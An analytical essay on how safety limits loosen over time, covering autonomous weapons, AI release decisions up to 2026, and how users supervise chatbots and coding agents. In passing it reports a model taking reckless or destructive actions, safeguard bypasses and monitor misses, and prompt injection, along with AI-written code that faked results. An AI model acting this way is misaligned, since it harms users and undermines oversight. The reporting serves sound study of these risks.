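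Defenders of these systems reply that demanding more human control can lead to more deaths. War on the Rocks gives ship self-defence as a case where involving a person in the decision can work less well than leaving them out. Amoroso and Tamburrini (2019), who favour rules on human control, accept that a milder form may be enough for some defensive weapons in very limited environments. Even Hawley thinks a high level of automation is clearly necessary when many ballistic missiles arrive at once.

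These replies justify automatic fire against missiles, but not extending it to crowded airspace, which was the mistake made with Patriot. Bode and Watts's history also partly supports the defenders, since it dates the loss of control to the arrival of supersonic aircraft and better missiles, before habit played a part. Two of their accidents are also weak evidence about automation, because the crews themselves decided to fire, with poor information about their targets. These were the shootings down of Malaysia Airlines flight MH17 over Ukraine in 2014 and a Ukrainian airliner over Tehran in 2020.

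It is also unclear how much the norm constrains states. Brazil operates air defences and is among the states pressing hardest for a binding treaty on autonomous weapons, so using an automatic gun on a ship evidently doesn't stop a government from wanting strict rules elsewhere. The best support for Bode and Watts is a written policy that exempted existing practice.

### The Pentagon's directive

In November 2012 the US Department of Defense issued Directive 3000.09, its policy on autonomy in weapons. It defines an autonomous weapon as one that, once activated, can select and engage targets without further human intervention. The directive allows such weapons without requiring a person to approve each shot. Their design must let commanders and operators exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force", and senior officials must approve most of them before development and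 again before use.

The 2012 version exempted supervised systems that defend crewed ships, vehicles and bases against sudden or overwhelming attacks, provided they didn't select people as targets. The exemption covered Phalanx and similar weapons. Officials already knew these weapons, so familiarity helped determine which systems needed close scrutiny.

The January 2023 revision kept the phrase about human judgment, still without specifying how much judgment is appropriate. It made the process stricter by adding the department's ethical principles for AI and a working group to help officials with reviews. It also extended the exemption, which had originally protected people on board, to supervised systems that defend deployed drones and uncrewed vessels. This extension is small, but it looks like drift because the directive gives no evidence that automatic fire had become safer.

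In January 2026 the Secretary of War, Pete Hegseth, ordered in a memorandum that every department contract for AI services allow "any lawful use". (The Department of Defense had by then begun calling itself the Department of War.) In one heading, he promised to replace "utopian idealism" with "hard-nosed realism". The order left the decision about acceptable uses to the law and the department, which soon led to a dispute with Anthropic.

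### Ukraine and the talks in Geneva

In Ukraine, jamming has been the main reason to make drones more autonomous. A cheap attack drone usually depends on a radio link to its pilot, and the link often fails near the target, where jammers are strongest. Engineers on both sides have therefore added software that locks on to a target chosen by the pilot and steers the drone for the last stretch. Kateryna Bondar of the Center for Strategic and International Studies estimated in 2025 that autonomous navigation raised the share of drones hitting their targets from 10–20% to 70–80%. At those rates, a unit would need one or two drones per hit instead of five to ten.

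War explains this change much better than familiarity does. Ukraine had a measurable reason to automate the last part of the flight, and the pilot usually still chose the target. Some developers have gone further. In 2023 the Ukrainian maker of the Saker Scout drone said the drone had carried out some strikes without a person choosing the target. Such steps could become routine in the way Vaughan described. But evidence that a drone hits its target more often doesn't show that it can distinguish a soldier from a civilian, or from a soldier trying to surrender.

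Diplomats have moved more slowly than engineers. They discuss these weapons in Geneva under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, whose members decide by consensus. In 2023 the members asked a group of experts to draft elements of an agreement, leaving open whether it would be binding. In September 2025, 42 countries called the draft a good enough basis for negotiations, and a year later more than 70 did, according to Automated Decision Research's *Over 70 states now support elements work at CCW GGE* (2026). In August 2026 the UN and the Red Cross again appealed for binding rules, warning that the world was "dangerously close to crossing a moral red line", according to The Irish Times' *UN and Red Cross call for urgent rules on autonomous weapons* (2026). Løvold's *AI weapons treaty talks to conclude by 2028, CCW committee chair proposes* (2026) reports that 163 countries voted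 for a UN resolution on the subject on 29 October.

The conference that ended on 21 November 2026 still failed to open treaty negotiations. Jurist's *UN arms conference falls short of treaty mandate on autonomous weapons* (2026) attributes this to opposition from major military powers, including the United States, which preferred voluntary norms, and Russia, which argued that existing law already covers these weapons. The experts will instead spend 2027 and 2028 drafting an "instrument", and governments will decide afterwards whether it binds them. The Swiss president of the conference called this a significant step forward, while the Red Cross regretted the lack of a clear mandate to negotiate.

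Russia's position looks somewhat like the tacit acceptance that Bode and Watts describe, since it treats autonomous weapons as a variation on weapons that existing law already covers. But military powers also have an interest in keeping weapons they expect to need, which would explain their votes even if no one had grown used to Phalanx. Even after decades of automatic air defence, most governments wanted stricter rules, but the consensus rule let a few states block them.

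### Landmines

Anti-personnel mines, by contrast, became less accepted over time. Armies had laid them in vast numbers since the Second World War and regarded them as ordinary equipment. By the mid-1990s, the Red Cross estimated that mines were killing or injuring about 2,000 people a month, many of them civilians in places where the fighting had ended. A 1996 Red Cross review of 26 conflicts found little evidence that mines had given armies a decisive advantage. The case for a ban therefore rested on both the harm to civilians and doubts about the military benefit.

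In 1996, talks under the same Geneva convention tightened the restrictions on anti-personnel mines but did not ban them, because a ban needed consensus. Canada then invited willing governments to negotiate a ban outside the convention, and 122 of them signed a treaty in Ottawa in December 1997. The treaty bans using, producing, stockpiling or transferring the mines. The United States, Russia and China never joined. Although governments had long been familiar with mines, new evidence of the harm they caused led many to stop accepting them.

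That limit has since weakened along Russia's border. Estonia, Latvia and Lithuania left the treaty in December 2025, Finland in January 2026, and Poland in February. All five argued that Russia had become a greater threat since it invaded Ukraine, not that mines were less dangerous to civilians than people had thought in 1997. They openly chose to accept more risk for more protection. Habituation seems to have had little to do with it, since these countries had spent years without the weapon. Norway also borders Russia but stayed in the treaty, so the threat alone does not explain why the others left.

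The treaty's rules on leaving slowed the change a little. A state must give six months' notice, and if it is at war when the notice expires, it remains bound until the war ends. Ukraine, already at war, announced in 2025 that it was suspending the treaty, although the treaty does not provide for suspension. The five other states had to explain their decisions in public and win votes in their parliaments, whereas an AI company can change its limits on military use by editing a web page.

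### What AI companies allow armies to do

On 10 January 2024, OpenAI removed "military and warfare" from the forbidden uses of its models listed in its usage policy, but kept a ban on using its services to develop weapons or harm people. It said it wanted clearer rules and that some national security work, such as the cybersecurity tools it was building with a Pentagon research agency, fitted its mission. That December it announced a partnership with the weapons maker Anduril on defences against drones, and in June 2025 it won a Pentagon contract worth up to $200 million.

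The contracts are a better explanation for this than familiarity. ChatGPT was barely a year old, and OpenAI cited work it wanted to do, not a record of safe military use. The old wording was arguably too broad, since it could have ruled out harmless office work for an army. That would be a sensible reason to narrow it, but not evidence that the models had become safe enough for combat.

In 2018 about 4,000 Google employees objected to Project Maven, a Pentagon programme that used AI to analyse drone video. In response, Google decided not to renew its contract and pledged not to build AI for weapons, or for surveillance that violated international norms. On 4 February 2025 it deleted the list of uses it would not pursue. In a post explaining the new principles, senior executives Demis Hassabis and James Manyika pointed to global competition and argued that democracies should lead in AI. They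 also wrote that AI was becoming "as pervasive as mobile phones and the internet itself".

Google's own explanation cited people's familiarity with AI, but the fact that billions of people use AI for everyday tasks doesn't show how reliably it would pick targets. Google offered no new evidence that AI weapons had become safer, so dropping the pledge was drift. Competition and the prospect of government business probably mattered more than familiarity. Five months later, Google won a Pentagon agreement worth up to $200 million. Anthropic won one on the same terms that month while keeping its own ban on autonomous weapons, so the Pentagon did not then require every supplier to give up such limits.

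### Anthropic and the Pentagon

American defence and intelligence agencies had used Anthropic's model Claude since 2024. The US District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026) sets out the undisputed facts of what followed. Anthropic's policy already accommodated military customers by allowing foreign intelligence analysis and offensive cyber operations, but it had always forbidden lethal autonomous warfare and mass surveillance of Americans. These limits existed only in the contract, because Anthropic could not see or block what the military did with Claude.

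In autumn 2025 the Pentagon asked Anthropic to drop every restriction and allow "all lawful uses". Anthropic agreed to drop most of them but kept its two bans. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, argued that testing had shown Claude wasn't reliable enough for lethal autonomous warfare, where a mistake could be very serious. He also argued that AI made possible forms of surveillance that lawmakers had not foreseen. Better test results would be a reason to revisit the weapons ban, but they alone would not settle the argument about surveillance, which was partly about rights.

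Hegseth met Amodei on 24 February 2026. He praised Claude's "exquisite capabilities" and called Anthropic's concerns understandable, but said that other suppliers had never raised them. He gave the company until 5 p.m. on 27 February to accept. If it refused, he would label it a supply-chain risk and cut it off from defence work, or perhaps use emergency powers to compel it to supply Claude without the restrictions. Anthropic refused. At 3:47 p.m. on 27 February, President Trump ordered all federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's products. Hegseth announced the supply-chain label that day and barred defence contractors from doing business with the company. Within hours, OpenAI announced an agreement to put its models on the Pentagon's classified network.

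On 27 August, Judge Rita Lin ruled for Anthropic on most of its claims, finding that the government had unlawfully punished the company for its criticism, denied it due process and misused the law on supply-chain risks. She wrote that the Pentagon was free to choose another supplier, but that its measures came from "a desire to make a public example out of Anthropic". But the Pentagon had also labelled the company a supply-chain risk under a second law, and on 25 September a federal appeals court in Washington upheld that label by two votes to one. ABC News' *Federal appeals court upholds Pentagon designation of Anthropic as supply chain risk* (2026) reports the majority's view that Claude could be unreliable in military operations because of its restrictions and the unresolved dispute. Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson dissented because she did not think the law covered "a contractor's honest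 and upfront enforcement of restrictions".

On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case. It argued that the ruling gives the Secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label* (2026). In November, Morse (2026) thought a rehearing was likely (*The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*).

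The dispute is mainly about who should set the limit on autonomous weapons. Thayer (2026), in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling*, argues that an army can't depend on a supplier that reserves control over lawful military uses. The worry is reasonable for a system soldiers rely on in battle, and elected governments have a better claim than companies to decide how a country fights. But no American statute banned autonomous weapons, so allowing "all lawful uses" would have left the limit largely to the Pentagon's directive, which the Pentagon can rewrite.

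The war with Iran doesn't explain the Pentagon's demand well, because the Pentagon made the demand in autumn 2025, before the war began. The United States was fighting Iran by April 2026, when the appeals court declined to suspend the label and its judges mentioned "an active military conflict", according to Washington Examiner's *Anthropic loses bid to block Pentagon’s ‘supply chain risk’ designation*. By then the military had also confirmed that it was using advanced AI tools in the war, with humans making the final decisions, as Fox News' *US military confirms use of ‘advanced AI tools’ in Iran conflict* reports. Familiarity may have helped to create the demand, since government customers had been pleased with Claude and wanted to use it more widely. But their satisfaction came from work done while both bans were in force, so it was no evidence of how Claude would perform as an autonomous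 weapon.

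## Decisions to release language models, from GPT-2 to 2026

Anthropic and the Pentagon fought over what a customer could do with a model it already had. AI companies also decide who gets a model, and their practice has changed a great deal. In 2019, OpenAI held back a language model that could write a few coherent paragraphs. In 2025, it gave away far stronger ones. By then, the company had either stopped worrying or learned which of its worries were justified.

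### GPT-2 in four steps

A language model writes by repeatedly predicting the next word. OpenAI's GPT-2 learned to do this from 8 million web pages and had 1.5 billion parameters, the numbers that training adjusts. In *Better language models and their implications* (2019), OpenAI feared that people would use GPT-2 to write misleading news articles, impersonate others, fill social media with faked or abusive posts, and automate spam and phishing. It therefore released only a much smaller version and withheld the full model's weights, the trained values of its parameters. Anyone who had the weights could run the model or retrain it for a new purpose.

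OpenAI called its decision to delay releasing the full GPT-2 model an experiment and admitted that it might be wrong. It knew that other groups could build a copy, but hoped the delay would give researchers time to discuss the consequences. According to *On the Opportunities and Risks of Foundation Models* (2021), OpenAI also hoped to gain time to test for bias, prepare for misuse and let society adapt.

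In May 2019 OpenAI decided on a staged release, publishing larger versions one at a time and checking for problems after each. It also shared the full model with outside researchers. A team at Cornell University asked people to rate the credibility of text from three of the versions on a 10-point scale.

| Release in 2019 | Parameters | Share of full size | Credibility |
|---|---|---|---|
| February | 124 million | 8% | not given |
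| May | 355 million | 23% | 6.07 |
| August | 774 million | 50% | 6.72 |
| November | 1.5 billion | 100% | 6.91 |

When OpenAI published the full model in November, it reported "no strong evidence of misuse so far" but acknowledged that it could not know of every threat. However, researchers at the Middlebury Institute had retrained GPT-2 to write propaganda for four extremist ideologies. OpenAI's detector recognised the full model's text about 95% of the time, which the company thought too low to rely on the detector alone.

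If 1 in 100 articles is machine-written and a detector correctly classifies 95% of each kind, then among 10,000 articles it would flag 95 of the 100 machine-written ones and 495 of the 9,900 written by people. About five in six of its flags would be wrong. OpenAI had estimated in August that a detector would need to be right at least 99.9% of the time to work, but it released the full model without having such a detector.

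In November, OpenAI also argued that the full model's text was only slightly more credible than that of the version already public since August. The gain was 0.19 points, compared with 0.84 over the May version. OpenAI was using the latest release as its baseline, much as NASA's reviewers had judged burnt O-rings against the damage that the last review had accepted.

Meanwhile, keeping the full model secret offered less and less protection. By August, more than five groups had told OpenAI that they had replicated GPT-2, and Nvidia had trained a similar model more than five times as large. Days after the August release, two computer scientists from Brown University published their own full-size copy.

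OpenAI had reason to call this learning, because it moved in steps, gathered evidence and left open the possibility of stopping. Its final report, as MIT Technology Review described it, recommended both staging and research partnerships for future models. But OpenAI had not set a level of misuse or detection at which it would stop, and it continued despite worrying findings. In the August post announcing its next release, OpenAI wrote that research on the credibility of synthetic text made it "generally more cautious" about releases.

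### From a waiting list to open weights

OpenAI introduced GPT-3, a model with 175 billion parameters, in 2020. In the company's tests, people could tell its short news articles from human ones only 52% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. This gave the fear of convincing fake news better support than it had in 2019. OpenAI kept the weights and sold access through its own servers, where it could watch for misuse and cut customers off. Developers had to join a waiting list until November 2021, when OpenAI dropped it, citing better safeguards, including a content filter and models trained to follow instructions.

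On 30 November 2022, OpenAI opened ChatGPT to the public as a free "research preview", without a waiting list, but kept the weights private. It justified the launch by citing lessons from GPT-3 and training on human feedback, which had made harmful answers less common. The underlying model was a fairly small improvement on what developers could already use, but their experience was little evidence of how the general public would use a chatbot. Within two months, ChatGPT had an estimated 100 million users. Helen Toner, then on OpenAI's board, later said that the board had learned of the launch from Twitter.

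With GPT-4, OpenAI did much more of its checking before release. The company finished training the model in August 2022 and released it in March 2023. In between, more than 50 outside experts tried to make it misbehave, and a research group tested whether it could copy itself and gather resources without human help. It could not do so effectively. OpenAI also trained GPT-4 to refuse dangerous requests more often. The company withheld the model's weights, size, design and training data, citing competition and safety, so outsiders learned less about GPT-4 than they had about GPT-2.

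The Financial Times reported in April 2025 that testers had been given six months with GPT-4, while some testers of a new OpenAI model had less than a week. OpenAI replied that automated tests had made the work more efficient. This could be true, since a computer can run thousands of test questions overnight. But automation does less to speed up the search for dangers that nobody has yet written a test for.

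Other companies were publishing weights, sometimes sooner than planned. Stability AI meant to host its image generator Stable Diffusion before releasing the weights, but *The Gradient of Generative AI Release* (2023) records that the weights leaked 12 days after the hosted release. In February 2023, Meta offered approved researchers the weights of its language model LLaMA, which leaked in about a week. That July, Meta let almost anyone download the next version. A year later it published Llama 3.1, which it considered competitive with GPT-4. Meta had tested whether the model helped people plan chemical or biological attacks, and found no significant advantage over using the internet alone.

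In August 2025, OpenAI published the weights of two language models, its first such release since GPT-2. Before releasing the larger one, which had about 117 billion parameters, OpenAI retrained it to be as dangerous as it could in biology and hacking, assuming that an attacker would do the same. The retrained model stayed below the company's threshold for high risk and added little to what other open models could do. OpenAI had never run this test on GPT-2. Publishing weights had become normal by 2025, but the company also had better evidence about what it was publishing.

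### The dispute over GPT-2 in 2025

Five months before releasing those weights, OpenAI published a new explanation of its caution in 2019. *OpenAI’s ex-policy lead accuses the company of ‘rewriting’ its AI safety history* (Nolan, 2025) describes the argument that followed. OpenAI wrote that it had once expected artificial general intelligence, AI that can match people at all mental work, to arrive in a sudden leap. On that view, a company could practise for the leap only by treating weak systems with "outsized caution relative to their apparent power," which OpenAI said it had done with GPT-2. It now expected gradual progress and favoured iterative deployment, which means releasing a system, watching how people use it and improving the safeguards.

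Miles Brundage, OpenAI's former head of policy research, had helped plan the GPT-2 release. He replied that it had been iterative deployment all along, since OpenAI had released the model in stages and shared what it learned. He said that none of the caution had depended on a belief in a sudden leap. An immediate release would probably have been harmless in hindsight, but he thought that this did not make it responsible given what people knew in 2019.

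OpenAI's posts from 2019 mostly support Brundage's account. They discuss propaganda, spam and the ease of copying the model, not a leap to general intelligence. OpenAI's new account also has some support. In November 2019 the company said it had kept to its release schedule, even though larger models were already out, to give developers of future powerful models a "test case". The schedule was therefore partly practice for later releases, which would be just as useful if progress were gradual.

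Brundage objected most to the burden of proof he saw in the new account. He feared that people who urge caution would need "overwhelming evidence of imminent dangers", and that without it the company would "just keep shipping". Thiokol's engineers had faced that burden the night before *Challenger*'s last flight.

Nolan recalls that many academics in 2019 thought OpenAI's fears were overblown, and that some suspected a publicity stunt. Others defended the delay in releasing the full GPT-2 model. The Gradient's *OpenAI Shouldn’t Release Their Full Language Model* argued that fakes had never been so easy to make, and that people had never relied so heavily on social media for the truth.

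An advantage of iterative deployment is that millions of users will find problems that a laboratory misses. Robert Trager of the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative told Nolan that the approach works best when a company releases often and changes little each time. He doubted that OpenAI's future models would differ so little from one another. A company may also learn of a problem only after it has caused harm that cannot be undone.

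### The restriction on Claude Mythos

On 24 February 2026, Anthropic's staff began using an early version of a new model, Claude Mythos Preview. The company had been worried enough about the model's abilities to check its behaviour for 24 hours first, a step it had never taken before using a model internally. In tests, Mythos Preview found and exploited flaws, unknown to the software's makers, in major operating systems and web browsers. On 7 April, Anthropic announced that it would not offer the model to the public.

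Anthropic instead gave access to companies and organisations that maintain important software, so that they could repair flaws before attackers found them. Its *Project Glasswing* lists Apple, Google, Microsoft and other launch partners, along with more than 40 other organisations. By June, about 150 organisations had received the model, according to TechSpot's *Anthropic launches powerful Fable 5 model publicly, while keeping Mythos restricted* (2026).

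OpenAI held back GPT-2 because of what people might do with it, whereas Anthropic restricted Mythos Preview after seeing the model demonstrate a dangerous capability. Even so, Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Mythos Preview notes that the restriction was not required by the company's safety framework, its published policy on which dangerous capabilities trigger which safeguards. Anthropic imposed the restriction voluntarily and could decide when to lift it.

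The company did state a condition. The programmer Simon Willison quotes its plan to develop safeguards that "detect and block the model's most dangerous outputs", and to try them first on a less risky model. Willison, who was not among the partners, thought the delay was reasonable because it gave defenders more time. But the condition included no numerical threshold, unlike the engine-shutdown rates that airlines had to meet before flying twin-engine jets farther from an airport.

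Nine weeks later, on 9 June, Anthropic released a successor in two forms. Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5* (2026) says that both use the same underlying model. Fable 5 was available to everyone and had extra safeguards. Mythos 5 lacked some of these and was available only to approved partners. Smaller AI systems called classifiers checked each conversation with Fable 5 for risky requests in areas such as hacking and biology. When they found one, a weaker model, Claude Opus 4.8, answered instead. This happened in fewer than 5% of sessions.

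In the month before the launch, Anthropic doubled the number of researchers and engineers working on these safeguards. Its staff, outside firms and the American and British governments spent thousands of hours trying to break them, according to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026). Nobody found a universal jailbreak, a single trick that unlocks a wide range of forbidden abilities.

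The timing also suited Anthropic's business, since the launch came just over a week after the company had confidentially filed to sell shares to the public (Fortune, 2026). Still, the decision to release mostly reflected learning. The public received the model without most of its hacking ability, and Fable 5 did about as well as Opus 4.8 on hacking tests. The classifiers gave less protection against the model's own mistakes. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for the new models reports that Mythos 5 still sometimes took reckless or destructive actions to finish a user's task. Anthropic judged the overall risk from such behaviour very low, but acknowledged that general release created new ways for harm to arise.

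The US government accepted less risk than Anthropic did. On 12 June it barred foreign nationals from using either model, an order that Bloomberg's *Anthropic Shuts Down Mythos Access After Sweeping US Order* (2026) called unprecedented. Anthropic could not check users' nationality, so it cut off everyone. Amazon researchers had found a way to make Fable 5 identify software flaws and, in one case, show how to exploit one. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) reports that several weaker models found the same flaws, and that every model the company tested could produce the same exploit. Anthropic trained a new classifier that blocked the technique more than 99% of the time but also refused more harmless coding requests. The government lifted the order on 30 June, and Fable 5 returned the next day.

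Anthropic objected that a general standard of withdrawing models over such narrow bypasses would stop nearly all new releases. Its tests support the view that this bypass added little danger. But the government could at least act on its doubts, because the model ran on servers that Anthropic controlled, whereas nobody could have withdrawn Llama 3.1 once its weights were public.

The public therefore waited nine weeks for a model of this class with safeguards. The version without safeguards was still restricted in November 2026, though less tightly. In August, Anthropic had announced access through one of its security products (*Bringing the cybersecurity capabilities of Claude Mythos 5 to more defenders*). By November, organisations doing security or biomedical research could apply for the newest version (Anthropic, *Claude Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2*, 2026). OpenAI also gives only vetted users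 unrestricted access to its models with strong hacking skills, according to Axios' *Anthropic releases Mythos-level model for general use* (2026).

### Absent harm, better safeguards or a rival's release

The absence of harm partly explains OpenAI's decision to release GPT-2, though the company had few ways to see what people did with the weights they downloaded. It does not explain later releases well, because some of the feared harms did appear. Since 2024, OpenAI has repeatedly closed accounts used by propagandists, most of whom reached few people. In November 2025, Anthropic reported that Chinese state-sponsored hackers had used Claude against about 30 organisations and had broken into a few.

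Better safeguards explain more of the access that companies gave to GPT-3, GPT-4 and Fable 5. For models that stay on a company's servers, it is hard to argue that the standard has simply fallen since 2019, because testers now look for dangers that nobody checked for in GPT-2, and Anthropic held Mythos back when customers would have paid for it. The best evidence that the standard has fallen is that testing periods have become shorter. Safeguards can't justify publishing weights, however, because anyone who has the weights can retrain the model to stop refusing.

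Companies have clearly loosened their standard for releasing model weights, in large part because rivals have released theirs. Companies often judge a release by its marginal risk, which is the risk a model adds to what other available models and tools already pose. This is sensible for a single decision, since withholding a model does little good if people can download its equal elsewhere. But a rival's release reduces the benefit of withholding a model without showing that the model is safe.

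Marginal risk can also stay small while the total grows. Suppose every company refuses to publish a model that would add more than 10% to the existing risk, and each new model adds exactly that much. After ten releases the risk is

1.1¹⁰ ≈ 2.6

times what it was at the start, although every company kept to its limit.

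## AI assistants and agents in daily use

Once a company has released a model, its users set their own limits. They decide which tasks to hand over, which answers to check and, if the model can act on their computer, whether to approve each step. Few users write these limits down, so researchers have looked for them in interviews, chat histories and software settings.

### From the television set to Replika

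Roger Silverstone, Eric Hirsch and David Morley set out domestication theory in 1992, drawing on a British project about how families lived with televisions, computers and other media at home. Haddon (2007), in *Roger Silverstone's legacies*, recalls that the name came from the taming of wild animals.

The theory describes four processes. In appropriation, a household acquires a device and decides on what terms to accept it. In objectification, it gives the device a physical and symbolic place in the home. In incorporation, it fits the device into daily routines. In conversion, its members use the device to tell other people something about themselves. For a television, these might be arguing over the price, putting the set in a corner of the living room, watching the news at dinner, and talking at work about last night's programme.

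All four appear in accounts from users of Replika, a companion app in which people create a character and talk to it. For *Wild dreams and small routines*, Depounti and Natale (2025) interviewed 20 women in late 2023, most of whom used the app every day. Several got the app because they loved science fiction, and one got it while recovering from foot surgery, when she had run out of things to watch. Since an app takes up no space in a room, the women gave it a place mostly by giving it a role, such as husband, study partner or "the ultimate assistant butler".

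Most of the women had also made Replika part of their routine, often talking to it in the morning and again after work. One called it on Thursdays for encouragement before a shopping trip. Another asked it in the shop what to buy instead of paneer, and it suggested tofu. The app's maker encouraged the habit by giving virtual coins and gems to users who logged in seven days in a row. The women found it harder to tell other people about Replika. One was embarrassed to admit that the connection felt genuine, and another complained that the people around her had seen too many bad films about AI.

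These women used Replika routinely, but it did not come to seem ordinary to them. Some thought it was partly sentient, and others described a spiritual bond. When the app began to repeat that it was an AI without feelings, several concluded that its makers had censored it or were suppressing its emotions. This is a worrying sign for anyone relying on disclaimers to keep users' beliefs accurate, although the women were keen volunteers from online fan communities and may not resemble most users.

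Replika's maker changed how the app responded in a series of updates in 2023. In *The quasi-domestication of social chatbots*, Neff and Nagy studied how users on Reddit coped. They call Replika "quasi-domesticated" because people had to keep finding new ways to fit it into their lives, whereas a television stays much the same after a family has got used to it.

People can get used to a new chatbot quickly. *How AI Companionship Develops* (Hwang, Li and colleagues, 2025) reports a study in which 110 people who already had AI companions tried an unfamiliar, generic chatbot. By the third week, they saw it in much the same way as their own companion. People without that experience might take longer.

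### Routine use without much trust

Students who use ChatGPT for coursework have been warier. *From Tutor to Confidant* (Ammari, Chen and colleagues, 2025) analysed the chat histories of 36 American undergraduates from December 2022 to January 2024. When an answer was poor, students usually reworded the question. When ChatGPT kept making confident mistakes, they often ended the session, and repeated bad experiences seemed to make them more sceptical in general. But they often went back to working with it if it apologised or corrected itself, although an apology is poor evidence that the next answer will be right.

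In *If You're Not Doing It, Somebody Else Is*, Viana, Erickson and colleagues (2026) interviewed 36 graduate students who worked at an American university. All but one used language models, and 35 described made-up answers. One student's chatbot had recommended sterilising live frogs with ethanol, which would have killed them. In response, 31 students checked answers against other sources, 35 kept some tasks or information away from the models, and 22 had stopped using them for particular jobs.

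Viana and colleagues describe a cycle in which a failure reveals a risk, the user finds a way to manage it, and the user then finds a reason to tolerate the remaining risk until the next failure. Of the students, 29 cited efficiency as a reason to tolerate the risk, and 15 cited their peers' use of the tools. These students kept using tools they distrusted because they thought stopping would leave them worse off. Their continued use is therefore weak evidence that they had come to think the tools were safe.

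Users were better at noticing sudden failures than gradual ones. One doctoral student had relied on ChatGPT for statistical programming for so long that they forgot how to set up a basic table of data. The student realized this only after accepting code with a hidden function that produced the expected graph regardless of the data.

Domestication theory predicts that people will give a chatbot a role and a routine, make household rules about it, and revise them when the product changes. It does not predict whether they will judge its dangers correctly. Routine use went with exaggerated ideas of what the app was among the Replika users, and with suspicion among the graduate students. Habits also do not always deepen. *Intimate Strangers by Design* (2026) found that regular use of AI companions did not always lead to a loss of self-control, and that some people gradually stopped using the companion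 once it had served its purpose.

Risks might go unexamined once handing a task to AI becomes routine. People stop deciding each time whether to hand it over, and a rule they made for last year's model may still be in force for this year's. A person usually still has to act on a chatbot's answer, but an agent can act by itself, so the routine may include giving it permission to act.

### Letting a coding agent act alone

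Claude Code is Anthropic's agent for writing and running software. Anthropic says users spend an average of 20 hours a week with it. It originally asked for approval before running a command or changing a file, unless the user had told it not to.

Anthropic's researchers examined millions of interactions for *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026). New users let Claude Code approve all its own actions in roughly 20% of sessions, while experienced users did so in more than 40%. Resilient Cyber's *The human in the loop illusion* gives the points of comparison as fewer than 50 sessions and about 750. Experienced users also interrupted the agent more, in about 9% of turns compared with 5% for new users. (A turn is one stretch of work by the agent between messages from the user.)

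People who approve an agent's actions less carefully also interrupt it more often, and the two habits are compatible. Someone who is asked to approve every action can stop a bad one by refusing it, but someone who has switched the approval prompts off has to step in while the agent is working. Experienced users may therefore have moved from checking each action in advance to intervening when something seems wrong.

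This reading is plausible, but we can't tell from the figures whether the new kind of supervision is as safe. Unlike a refusal, an interruption may come after the action, which is too late if the agent has just deleted a database. People also interrupt for reasons unrelated to danger, such as adding a detail or changing their minds. People who disliked the agent had probably stopped using it long before their 750th session, so some of the difference may come from who stayed.

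Anthropic said the gradual rise in automatic approval suggested "a steady accumulation of trust", but that some users may have been adjusting a cautious default to suit themselves. A user's own record justifies only limited trust. By the 3/*n* rule, 750 sessions without a serious accident show with about 95% confidence that the accident rate is no higher than about one in 250 sessions. Many people who use an agent for 20 hours a week would want a much lower rate.

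### What a click is worth

Claude Code users who keep approval prompts on almost always approve the request. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* reported a 93% approval rate and warned of "approval fatigue", in which people stop paying attention to what they approve. By August 2026 the rate was 97%, according to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026).

A high approval rate doesn't prove carelessness, because if 99% of commands are harmless, a perfect reviewer would approve 99% of them. To find out whether people were reading the prompts, Anthropic had 1,053 paid testers do coding work in a test environment. Partway through each session, one prompt showed a clearly dangerous command instead of the real one. The dangerous command was only displayed as text, so approving it did no harm. Only 143 testers (13.6%) refused it. The refusal rate was about 17%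 early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts. This decline resembles the fading response to repeated security warnings in the brain-imaging experiments.

Anthropic gave the same commands to auto mode, in which a separate AI system checks the agent's actions and blocks those that look dangerous. That system blocked 937 of the 1,053.

| | Auto mode blocked it | Auto mode allowed it |
|---|---|---|
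| Tester refused it | 137 | 6 |
| Tester approved it | 800 | 110 |

These counts are derived from the totals that Anthropic published. The testers had been clicking through prompts all day, and adding their judgement to the automatic check would have stopped only six more commands, raising the share stopped from 89.0% to 89.6%.

However, the testers were not working on their own projects and had nothing to lose. Anthropic also makes the product and had a commercial reason to prefer fewer interruptions. It says that users whose agents work in auto mode ship more code. Its evidence from real use also favors auto mode but is weaker. Among sessions that its safety systems had flagged, serious harm that the user had not explicitly asked for appeared in 6.3% of those with manual approval and 2.4% of those in auto mode. Users had chosen their own mode, so the two groups may have been doing different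 work.

The automatic check makes mistakes too. In an earlier test, it missed about nine (17%) of 52 real cases in which Claude had gone beyond what its user wanted. Anthropic said then that someone who carefully reviews every action might be worse off in auto mode, and it still recommends personal review for high-stakes changes to working systems.

On 14 August 2026 Anthropic began making auto mode the default for new Claude Code sessions on its individual and team plans. In October it announced the same default for most Claude apps. This formally loosened a limit, since a person no longer had to approve each action, but many users had already loosened it themselves. In June, a quarter of interactive sessions started with all permission checks bypassed, and almost half of active command-line users had written standing rules that approved some commands in advance. Many of those rules were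 broad enough to allow nearly anything.

The users' blanket rules look mostly like drift, since a few months without an accident is weak evidence about rare disasters. Anthropic's change looks more like learning, because the company measured how well the old safeguard worked, found that it worked badly, and replaced it with one that did better in the same test. Auto mode even disregards the broadest of the users' rules. People who see only a few important decisions would be a harder comparison. Users reject 39% of the whole plans that Claude Code presents for approval, so they evidently still read some of what an agent shows them.

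### Planted instructions and a clean record

The dangerous command that the testers faced did not come from an attacker. But agents also read emails, web pages and documents that strangers have written, and attackers can plant instructions in them. Security researchers call this prompt injection, and a language model has no fully reliable way to tell planted instructions from its user's.

In December 2025 the security researcher Johann Rehberger argued that the industry was becoming used to this weakness. His essay on Embrace The Red, *The Normalization of Deviance in AI*, borrows Vaughan's term and compares AI companies with NASA before the loss of *Challenger*. A model will not always follow instructions, especially when someone is trying to mislead it, yet companies let its output trigger actions with real consequences. Usually nothing goes wrong, and companies mistake the absence of a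 successful attack for strong security. Rehberger writes that they relax or skip human oversight "because 'it worked last time,'" in a passage that Willison (2025) quotes with approval in a post of the same title.

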